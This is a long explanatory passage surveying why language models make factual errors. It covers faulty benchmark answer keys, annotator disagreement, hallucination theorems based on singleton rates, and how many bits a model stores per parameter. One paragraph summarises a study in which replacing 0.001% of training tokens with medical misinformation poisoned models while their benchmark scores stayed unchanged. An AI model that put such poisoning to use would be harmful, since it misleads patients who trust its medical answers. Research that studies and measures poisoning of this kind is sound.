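Label noise explains much less of the error on obscure facts. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at each step. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It was 54.0 after they removed duplicates and balanced topics, and rose to 58.4 after they resolved conflicts between sources and accepted a range of values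 for numerical answers. Faulty questions and overly strict answer keys accounted for about a tenth of the gap to a perfect score. The final step removed questions that every leading model answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6.

### Why harder tests have more faulty questions

Choosing questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. If the test keeps only questions that models appear to get wrong, it keeps a fifth of the sound questions and nearly all of the faulty ones, so about 21% of the finished test is faulty.

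Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, used such a filter. According to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology answers. A later update to the post reports that Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the test, put the error rate at 18% after its own check.

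*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, is the largest audit of HLE. Its reviewers passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions affected only the worked explanation, which doesn't count towards the score. Where the question or answer changed, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Over the full test, it rose by 8 to 12 points in the paper's results table. Dividing the second gain by the first suggests that roughly a quarter of the questions had faults that affected scoring. The models had also looked more overconfident than they were. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. However, the reviewers used answers from leading models as part of their evidence, which could have biased some revisions towards what models tend to say.

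Correcting errors changed the results more in physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited faculty and graduate researchers to check six tests. In three of these tests, which draw on textbooks, competitions and similar problems, the experts reviewed 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the model. Many of the others were grading errors. For example, one grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

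The clearest comparison in that audit is on CMT-Benchmark, a condensed-matter test, because the audit kept the same grading method and 49 of the 50 questions, 29 of which it repaired. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% on the original test to 87.2% on the revised one. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, its accuracy rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, but the two scores cover different numbers of questions and come from different graders. Under the new grading, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges before any repairs.

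Early estimates of a test's error rate can be far too low. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, the group's test of very hard mathematics, and assumes a 10% error rate to be conservative. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026. Together these made up 42% of the test.

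The answer key for a coding test is a set of programs that check whether a submitted fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws, which is about 16% of the benchmark. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mentioned that name. If correct solutions always failed on the flawed tasks, a programmer who had never seen the official fixes could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

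OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated review with a human check found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers found 249. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, above the 70% ceiling one might expect if about 30% of tasks are broken. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass, so the high score doesn't prove memorization.

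### When corrections change the ranking

A model that has memorized a test's wrong labels can outrank a better model. On a test with 6% wrong labels, a model that gets 96% of the correctly labeled questions right and matches none of the wrong labels scores 90.2%. A model that gets 93% of the correctly labeled questions right and matches 60% of the wrong labels scores 91.0%.

Correcting a benchmark changes models' scores more reliably than their rankings. For each audit, the table gives one model's score before and after correction, where reported, and how correction affected the ranking of the models compared.

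| Test | Score before and after | Order after correction |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | – | Unchanged |
| MMLU, virology | Llama 3.1 405B, 57% to 93% | Changed |
| HLE, full test | GPT-5.2, 33.4% to 43.3% | Unchanged |
| HLE, revised questions | GPT-5.2, 14.4% to 52.5% | Changed, third to first |
| CMT-Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol, 61.0% to 87.2% | Unchanged |
| PHYBench (physics) | GPT-5.6-Sol, 26.5% to 90.2% | Changed, last to first |

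For FrontierMath, backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch AI's summary that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar.

Some of the reported changes in rank are weak evidence. In virology, the ten models that Gema and colleagues compared were within five percentage points of each other before correction, so small changes in score moved them many places. They also report that GPT-4's score in another subject fell from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones. Removing faulty questions from a single run could cause that drop only if about five sixths of the questions were faulty, so the two figures probably come from different runs. On PHYBench, the auditors reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing the faulty ones helps GPT-5.6-Sol more than its rivals, because their failures on other faulty questions still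 count.

The evidence that models memorize wrong answer keys is stronger in some cases than in others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 coding tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one task, it recalled a parameter from release notes that the tests required but the instructions did not ask for. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Gema and colleagues also suspect memorization in professional law, where models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. But many of the faulty questions are faulty because they do not specify a jurisdiction, and a model that assumes US law will match the key without having memorized it.

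### Questions on which informed people disagree

Some questions have no single right answer, so correcting the key doesn't help. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes an HLE question about metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model can't determine from the question's wording which one the grader expects.

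Researchers can estimate the Bayes error of such questions, the lowest error rate possible given only the input, by asking several people to answer each one. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) do this for questions with two possible answers by averaging the probability of the less likely answer over all questions. The calculation needs neither a trained model nor the questions themselves.

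Suppose five annotators answer four yes-or-no questions, and their votes split 5–0, 4–1, 3–2 and 5–0. The minority shares are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.15. If these shares were the true probabilities, the best possible predictor of a random annotator's answer would be wrong 15% of the time.

Five votes are usually too few to estimate the minority share accurately. If opinion on a question is evenly divided, the true minority share is 0.5, but five votes can split no more evenly than 3–2, so the observed share would average about 0.31 over many such questions. When the true split is 80–20, the bias is much smaller, with an average of 0.186 instead of 0.2. Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears as the number of annotators grows. It also disappears if one knows which answer is truly more common and averages the share of votes against it, even when those votes are in the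 majority.

They applied the method to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each test image had been labelled by about 50 people. After they merged the ten categories into two groups, the best image classifier's error appeared to be below the estimated floor, which should be impossible. This happened because the two sets of labels were based on different information. The original labels began as search terms for full-size pictures, while the 50 annotators saw only blurry thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels and disagreed more. Measured against the annotators' labels, the classifier's error was at or slightly above the floor.

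Annotators also disagree on language tests. In natural-language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Most people would say that "a man is walking his dog by the water" implies that he is outdoors, but he could be beside an indoor pool. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two standard tests, choosing pairs on which the original five annotators had split three to two. The error floor for each pair is one minus the share of votes for the most common label. Models of the time were almost always right on pairs where people largely agreed, but barely better than chance where people disagreed most.

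These estimates describe how well anyone could predict a random annotator's label, but that label is not always correct. If one annotator in five misreads a clear question, the estimated floor is 20%, even though a careful reader would never get it wrong. More votes make the estimate more precise, but separating ambiguity from carelessness requires asking the annotators for their reasons or consulting an expert.

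### False statements in training text

Random mistakes in training text tend to average out. Suppose 60% of the passages that answer some question are right, and the rest give many different wrong answers. A model that matches this text perfectly is wrong 40% of the time if it samples its answer, but always right if it gives the most likely one. This works as long as the correct answer is more common in the text than any single wrong answer.

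Learning the most common answer works better when a fact appears more often. Suppose each mention is wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and there is only one possible wrong answer. The most common answer is then wrong 30% of the time with a single mention, 7.8% with 11 mentions, and less than 0.01% with 101. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al., 2017) demonstrates the effect with images of handwritten digits. A network trained on 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one still classified more than 90% of test images correctly.

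Shared mistakes do not average out. If 60% of relevant passages repeat the same misconception, more text of the same kind only makes the model more certain of it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports this effect in a set of scanned documents. Where annotators had consistently made the same labelling mistake, models learned it as the rule and applied it confidently. For this reason, an automated check of the kind Northcutt and colleagues used found at most 23% of the wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues had already found that larger image models reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do.

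TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2021, is the classic test of shared misconceptions in language models. It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of popular myths and superstitions. The best model at the time gave truthful answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers had dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so these results need careful interpretation. By 2025, Haas and colleagues listed TruthfulQA among tests that leading models had saturated. Since the questions have been public for years, high scores don't show that models have stopped repeating less famous misconceptions.

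A small amount of false text can do harm if it is consistent and concentrated on one subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models produced more harmful medical statements but did as well as uncorrupted models on standard medical tests. The misinformation was a tiny share of the corpus but a much larger share of the text on the targeted topics, and that larger share determines which answer is most common.

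### Wrong rewards

Post-training can also introduce label noise. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program compares the model's answers with a key, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the program flips it at random with probability r. Right answers then earn 1 − r on average and wrong ones earn r, a difference of 1 − 2r. With r = 0.2, the difference is 60% of what it would be without errors, but training still favours right answers. A mistake in the key, by contrast, rewards the same wrong answer every time. This does little harm if the model never produces that answer, but more if the answer reflects a common misconception.

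Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training with wrong or random rewards improved the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did not help models from two other families, Llama and OLMo. The Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 24.1 when only wrong answers earned a reward, and 21.4 when rewards were random.

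A likely explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that it could often complete MATH-500 questions word for word when given the first part. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in its training data, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. The gains from wrong rewards on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence of how much label noise a model can tolerate when learning something new.

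## Why does pretraining produce errors on facts seen once or never?

A model trained only on true statements would still make factual errors, because no body of text contains every fact. A base model that has learned how people write about birthdays will supply a date for someone whose birthday it has never seen, and the date will nearly always be wrong. How often this happens depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next fact asked about never appeared in the training data. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the missing mass in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

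### Estimating what the data lacks

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of observations that occur exactly once, called singletons. Suppose a training set has ten documents, each stating one person's birthday. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and Ana, Ben and Chloe have one document each. Three of the ten observations are singletons, so the estimated probability that the next document is about somebody new is 30%.

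Removing one document at random and checking whether its fact appears in the other nine shows why this works. Facts about Einstein or Curie do appear there, but those about Ana, Ben and Chloe don't, so the removed document's fact is new 30% of the time. An eleventh document from the same source should contain a new fact about as often. A fact with probability p adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the expected share of singletons among N observations, which is also the probability that the fact is absent from N − 1 observations and appears in the next one.

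Ten documents are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a large sample gives one whatever the distribution of facts. An estimate from a million observations is within 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99% confidence, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in the supplement to their 2026 paper.

The estimate divides the number of facts seen once by the number of observations, not by the number of distinct facts. In the example, there are ten observations and three of the five people appear once, so the estimate is 30%, not 60%. Kalai and colleagues describe a case in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. This seems open to either reading, but their formal definition of the singleton rate divides the number of singletons by the number of training examples.

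### Why a calibrated model invents facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) connected this estimate to language models. One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that helps people type should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna". But if the same model writes such sentences by itself, nearly all of them will be false, even if it predicts true text well.

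The proof assumes that each training document contains at most one such statement and that all statements in the data are true. It also assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another, and that the model generates text without a prompt. The model is calibrated if, when we group statements by the probability it gives them, each group has the same total probability under the model as in real text.

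Suppose the missing mass is 30%, so that real text gives 30% of its probability to true statements that the training data lacks. A calibrated model must put nearly as much probability on unseen statements. It can't tell which of these are true, and almost all of them are false, so almost all of that 30% goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

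where n is the number of training documents. The third term is negligible for lunches, which allow an enormous number of false combinations of person, food, place and day. But it is large for birthdays. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, it equals 0.82, so the bound says almost nothing about them.

Kalai and Vempala also show that no bound of this kind can be much stronger. Their example is a model that spreads a probability equal to the singleton share evenly over all unseen statements, and the remaining probability evenly over the statements it has seen. It would be a very poor language model, but it is close to calibrated and its hallucination rate is at most the singleton share.

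### From generating answers to recognizing them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues obtained a more general bound that also covers prompts and abstention. They compared generating answers with judging whether a given answer is valid. In their classification test, half the answers are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are plausible errors drawn uniformly at random.

Any language model can serve as a classifier. A program looks up the probability that the model gives to an answer and accepts the answer if this is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid answers, then

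err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_class is its error rate on the classification test. The calibration gap, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted answers and their total probability in real text.

Suppose one person's birthday is missing from the data and the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The classifier rejects every date because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_class is 1/2. The classifier accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

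The proof deals separately with false answers that the classifier accepts and valid answers that it rejects:

- Each accepted false answer makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- Suppose the rejected valid answers make up a share m of the test. In real text, they have a total probability of 2m. The model's total probability on everything it rejects is within δ of this. At most |V|/|E| of that total can belong to valid answers, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model must spend the rest on errors.

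Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Cross-entropy training finds simple adjustments that reduce the loss, so it tends to produce calibrated models and to make δ small. For δ, the adjustment is to multiply the model's probability for every accepted answer by a factor s, then rescale so that all probabilities add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the model's total probability on the accepted answers minus their total probability in real text, so the size of the slope is δ. If δ is not zero, a model flexible enough to make this adjustment could still reduce its loss.

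A small δ is a weak requirement. Even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it. But the requirement rules out some ways of avoiding error. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, but its δ is close to 1 if its training text usually gives answers.

The bound applies to any cause of poor classification, including a lack of data or a model that cannot represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues also mention questions whose answers are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key.

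### The theorem for arbitrary facts

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, meaning no pattern in the data reveals them. To model such facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from a set of candidates, independently of the answers to other questions. In the training text, the response to a question is either the correct answer or an abstention such as "I don't know".

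If the training data doesn't contain an answer, the trained classifier can't depend on it, so we can treat the answer as if it were chosen at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts a share q of the possible dates for a person it has never seen. It will reject the true date with probability 1 − q and accept a random wrong date with probability q. The test weights these two mistakes equally, so the classifier is wrong half the time on this person, whatever q is. Missing answers therefore add half the missing mass to the classification error. The earlier bound doubles this contribution, which gives the whole missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates that mass.

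The resulting theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error, again with a probability of at least 99%, is no more than

sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N

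where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The table shows both formulas for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates for each person, and a δ of zero.

| Training examples, N | Least error for any calibrated model | Most error for the learner they describe |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No useful bound | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.180 | 0.201 |
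| 10 billion | 0.193 | 0.200 |

A nonzero δ must be subtracted from each value in the middle column. With a δ of 0.1, for example, the theorem places no constraint on a model trained on a million examples.

The bound at a million examples could be tighter. The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement includes separate allowances for error in the singleton estimate and for lucky guesses, but their sum is then replaced with a simpler, larger expression. At a million examples, the separate allowances add up to about 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the simpler expression. Using the separate allowances would raise the bound from 0.077 to about 0.155.

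### Singletons are evidence, not the errors themselves

The theorem is consistent with a model answering every singleton correctly. The learner in the right-hand column of the table memorizes every answer in its training data, including those that appear only once, and errs only on questions whose answers it has never seen. After training on the ten documents, it would know the birthdays of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Its error rate of about 30% would come entirely from people outside the ten documents, and the singletons only indicate how often such people come up.

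Some descriptions of the result encourage the misreading. The abstract of the 2026 version by Kalai and colleagues gives "one-off details" as an example of facts that lead to unavoidable errors. Santosh Vempala described the result more accurately in a talk on this work, saying the hallucination rate is at least the fraction of valid data that the model has not seen in training. Real models may also fail to learn a fact from a single mention, but the theorem doesn't require this, and only measurements can show how often it happens.

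The missing mass also leaves out questions that no document will ever answer. If no document will ever give a person's birthday, that birthday adds nothing to the missing mass or to the bound. But a user can still ask for it, and a base model may reply with a date.

### Facts with a partial pattern

Some facts follow from rules, so a model can get them right without having seen them. For example, a model can learn that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written it down. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic, and their theory gives no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

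Many facts are partly predictable. A person's lunch is easy to guess if they eat the same one every day, and a surname is a clue to where someone was born. For such facts, the lowest possible error when a model must answer is the missing mass multiplied by the chance that the best guess is wrong. With a missing mass of 20%, a clue that narrows each unseen birthday to one month of 30 days would reduce the error only to 19.3%. A clue that left two equally likely dates would reduce it to 10%.

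*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for scientific facts. It assumes that the data makes some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true. If a fraction γ of the model's guesses among these statements are true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood when γ is 1/2, and one per nine when γ is 0.1. A larger missing mass then leaves room for more discoveries and more falsehoods.

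To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two open models to propose a material's formula from its elements, its properties and a partly masked description of its crystal structure. The training data came from a November 2024 snapshot of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. As the singleton share of the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the models found steadily more of the new formulas. On unseen materials from the original snapshot, one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, produced more correct new formulas and more false ones.

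Varying the singleton share usually also changes the number of distinct items, which could explain the result. Uzunoglu and colleagues controlled for this by drawing 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements each time, and discoveries still rose with the singleton share. In these experiments, a singleton is a combination of elements, such as hydrogen and oxygen, that appears once, and one combination can form several materials, so the results support the general idea but don't directly test the theorem for arbitrary facts.

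### One wording, clean data and independent documents

The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that each answer can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when there are several. Different wordings also make singletons harder to count. If one document has "born on 4 March" and another has "04-03" for the same person, a program that compares strings counts two singletons, although the data contains one fact stated twice.

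Developers often remove duplicates from the training data, which is a bigger problem for the estimate. In the ten-document example, this would leave five documents about five different people. The Good–Turing estimate would rise from 30% to 100%, even though the original source is no more likely to mention somebody new. The estimate assumes independent draws from one source, and both deduplication and copying between web pages violate that assumption. The singleton rate in a deduplicated web corpus may therefore be a poor estimate of the missing mass.

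Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training data contains no errors. This strengthens their conclusion, because it means that models can hallucinate even without false statements in the data. They expect the mistakes in real data to raise error rates further.

### Changing the singleton share in experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They first used bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the share of singletons by making some facts much more common than others.

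As this share went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is one reason the hallucination rate could stay well below the singleton share. But the film experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missing facts. When fewer facts repeat, a sample of fixed size contains more distinct ones, so a bigram model has more ways to join the first half of one fact to the second half of another. Some of these errors occur because the model predicts each item from only the one before it.

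Miao and Kearns then kept the singleton share fixed and made the models less calibrated by counting some randomly chosen training facts twice. In some cases, doing this to 312 of the 5,000 training facts, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate. Repeating every fact had no effect because it left the proportions unchanged.

They also fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies. The results depended on the type of model and on when the repetition took place:

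| Model | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Little or no effect | Hallucination fell by about 40% in one test |
| T5-Large | Little or no effect | Hallucination fell |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | Hallucination fell by 8–10% | Hallucination rose |

The 40% reduction came from repeating 5% of the examples ten times, in data where 27.65% of the facts were singletons. With the repetition, the model's accuracy on direct questions about the biographies levelled off, whereas without it, accuracy kept slowly improving. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the smaller effect in GPT-2 may better indicate how repetition would affect them.

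Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making models more confident about some facts, so that they generate those facts more often and statements they are uncertain about less often. They warn that a model could insert the repeated facts where they don't belong.

### Why giving up calibration is not enough

Poor calibration reduces hallucination only if it makes the model generate fewer unseen statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove this within Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. Suppose at most K statements are true and there are |U| unseen statements, each equally likely to be true. Any particular unseen statement is then true with a probability of at most K/|U|, so

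expected hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/|U|)

If K/|U| is 1/365 and the model assigns 10% of its probability to unseen statements, its expected hallucination rate is at least 9.97%. This bound holds regardless of the model's calibration or the size of the training set. In this setting, a model is guaranteed never to hallucinate only if it never generates an unseen statement.

The result depends on the assumption that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. Das and Srivastava tried relaxing this assumption with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and language models judged whether each new output could be a review, and the share of outputs that failed closely tracked the share that were new. But this experiment tested whether outputs made sense, not whether they were true, and simple word-sequence models often produce nonsense.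 It is weak evidence about modern models, which can learn many of the patterns that separate plausible from implausible statements.

### Validity and breadth

Separate theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion without using calibration or counting singletons. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a game in which a learner sees valid strings from an unknown language, one at a time. The learner has a list of candidate languages but doesn't know which is the true one. Its goal is to eventually produce only new strings from the true language.

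Suppose every candidate language consists of the multiples of some whole number, and the learner has seen 12, 24 and 60. The true language could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. If the learner generates only multiples of 12, it never makes an error, because they belong to all six languages. But it misses two thirds of the true language if that language is the multiples of 4. If it generates all multiples of 4 instead, it covers that language fully but makes errors if the true language is the multiples of 12.

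In this simple game, more examples would eventually reveal the answer, since a string such as 16 would rule out the multiples of 12. For many richer lists, classical results from the 1960s show that valid examples alone never reveal the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any countable list of languages, a learner can still reach a point where all its new strings are valid. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts that their algorithm does this by giving up breadth. Early on it covers the language but makes errors, and later it becomes valid by generating less and less of the language.

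Under that paper's strict definition, a learner achieves breadth if, in the limit, it covers every string of the language that it hasn't yet seen. Kalai and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce some valid output.

Later work shows that the loss of breadth need not be total. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, give an algorithm whose output becomes valid while still covering a positive share of the true language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies learners that continue to make some errors. For every combination of hallucination rate and breadth, there is a collection of languages for which a learner can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. How much extra breadth a given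 hallucination rate allows is still an open question.

These results concern languages with rules and learners that see unlimited examples, whereas the singleton theorems concern facts without rules and a finite training set. They also describe what happens in the limit, so they don't give an error rate for any particular model. In both theories, the learner sees only valid examples and tries to cover things it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2018 algorithm by Hanneke and others that also gets feedback from a judge, such as a person, on whether its outputs are valid. This feedback lets it minimize hallucination with a reasonable amount of data, though not with a reasonable amount of computation.

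### What more data changes

More training data reduces the missing mass, but more slowly when there are many rare facts. Suppose each document mentions one of a million people, chosen at random with equal probability. A million documents leave a missing mass of about 37%, and five million leave less than 1%. Real facts are distributed much less evenly. Kalai and Vempala note that in collections with a long tail, a constant share of the items often appears only once, however large the collection grows. If there are infinitely many facts and the frequency of each falls with its rank r as 1/r^1.1, a hundred times more data reduces the missing mass by only about a third.

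A larger dataset also shrinks the correction for sample size, so the theorem's lower bound moves closer to the singleton rate. The bound can therefore rise as data grows, even while the error falls, because the bound starts well below the error.

More data can also reveal a rule that makes unseen cases predictable, as happens with spelling and grammar, and the assumption that facts have no pattern then fails. More data won't reveal such a rule for birthdays, and it doesn't reduce the number of wrong dates for each person. It also doesn't discourage a model trained to match text from supplying dates.

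The theorems don't explain every invented fact. Invented references to books and articles are among the most notorious hallucinations, yet most publications appear many times, in bibliographies, on authors' web pages and in catalogues. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect that few publications are missing from the training data, and suspect that limited model capacity is part of the cause.

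## How many facts can a model of a given size store?

A model can see a fact many times in training and still get it wrong, because its parameters hold a limited amount of information. This may be why models invent references even to well-documented publications, as Kalai and Vempala suspected. The error floor in this section is therefore the lowest error a model can reach with a fixed number of parameters. In most experiments on invented facts and random data, models store between one and four bits per parameter.

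### Measuring facts in bits

A fact with K equally likely answers takes log₂ K bits to store. A coin toss takes 1 bit and a birthday about 8.5. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a short proof that this sets a limit. If a computer stores each of W parameters in b bits, the model has at most 2^(bW) possible states. N questions with K possible answers each have K^N possible lists of answers. A model that can learn any of these lists needs a state for each one, so

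bW ≥ N log₂ K

With 16-bit parameters, a model can therefore store at most 16 bits of facts per parameter. Trained models store far less.

To measure how much less, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each person had a random birth date (67,200 options), birth city (200), university (300), major (100), employer (263) and pronoun (2), which together hold 47.6 bits per person. The model also had to learn which names appeared in the data. For a million names drawn from 160 million possible ones, that adds about 7.3 bits per person, for a total of 55 million bits.

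Models got partial credit for partial knowledge. A birth city contains 7.6 bits of information. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, so it gets credit for the other 5.6. It gets no credit for predicting phrases such as "was born in".

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held from 1 million to 500 million parameters. A model would thus need about 27 million parameters for a million people. With only 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. (An exposure is any sentence that states the fact, so one pass through a large corpus can contain thousands.)

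With 1,000 exposures, several common architectures stored about 2 bits per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much.

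At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Those sources contain about 20 billion words, so they are right only if the text averages less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, and nobody has measured that average.

### Why the estimates differ

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated how much a model had memorized by subtracting its total loss on the sequences from the total information in them. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised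 the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Longer training is one likely reason for the higher figure. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences in each. One of their models, with 6.86 million parameters, could store about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. With a dataset of that size, it would have trained on each sequence about 57,000 times. The tasks also differ, because a model trained on biographies has to extract the name and the fact from sentences that vary, and it uses some capacity on wording that isn't counted.

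But training time can't be the whole explanation. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 40,000 exposures to random facts and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets. They looked for the smallest model that got every fact right, whereas Morris and colleagues included datasets too large to memorize fully and counted partial information. Requiring perfect recall may lower the measured capacity, but no experiment has yet separated this effect from that of training time.

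Basareh and colleagues' main claim is that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width, the length of the vectors it works with. The limit on bits per parameter still holds, because the model's embedding table, the list of vectors that represent the entities, grows with the number of entities. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and needed a width of only 19. The embedding table holds 99% of that model's parameters. Counting only the 4,617 parameters outside the table would give 150 bits per parameter, which is impossible, but counting all the parameters gives 2.18.

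The lowest estimate comes from Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They made some random sequences much more common than others, because some facts appear much more often than others in real text. They trained their 12-layer models on the most common sequence about 4 million times and on the rarest about 40 times.

| Study | What the models memorized | Exposures per item | Bits per parameter |
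|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 | 1 |
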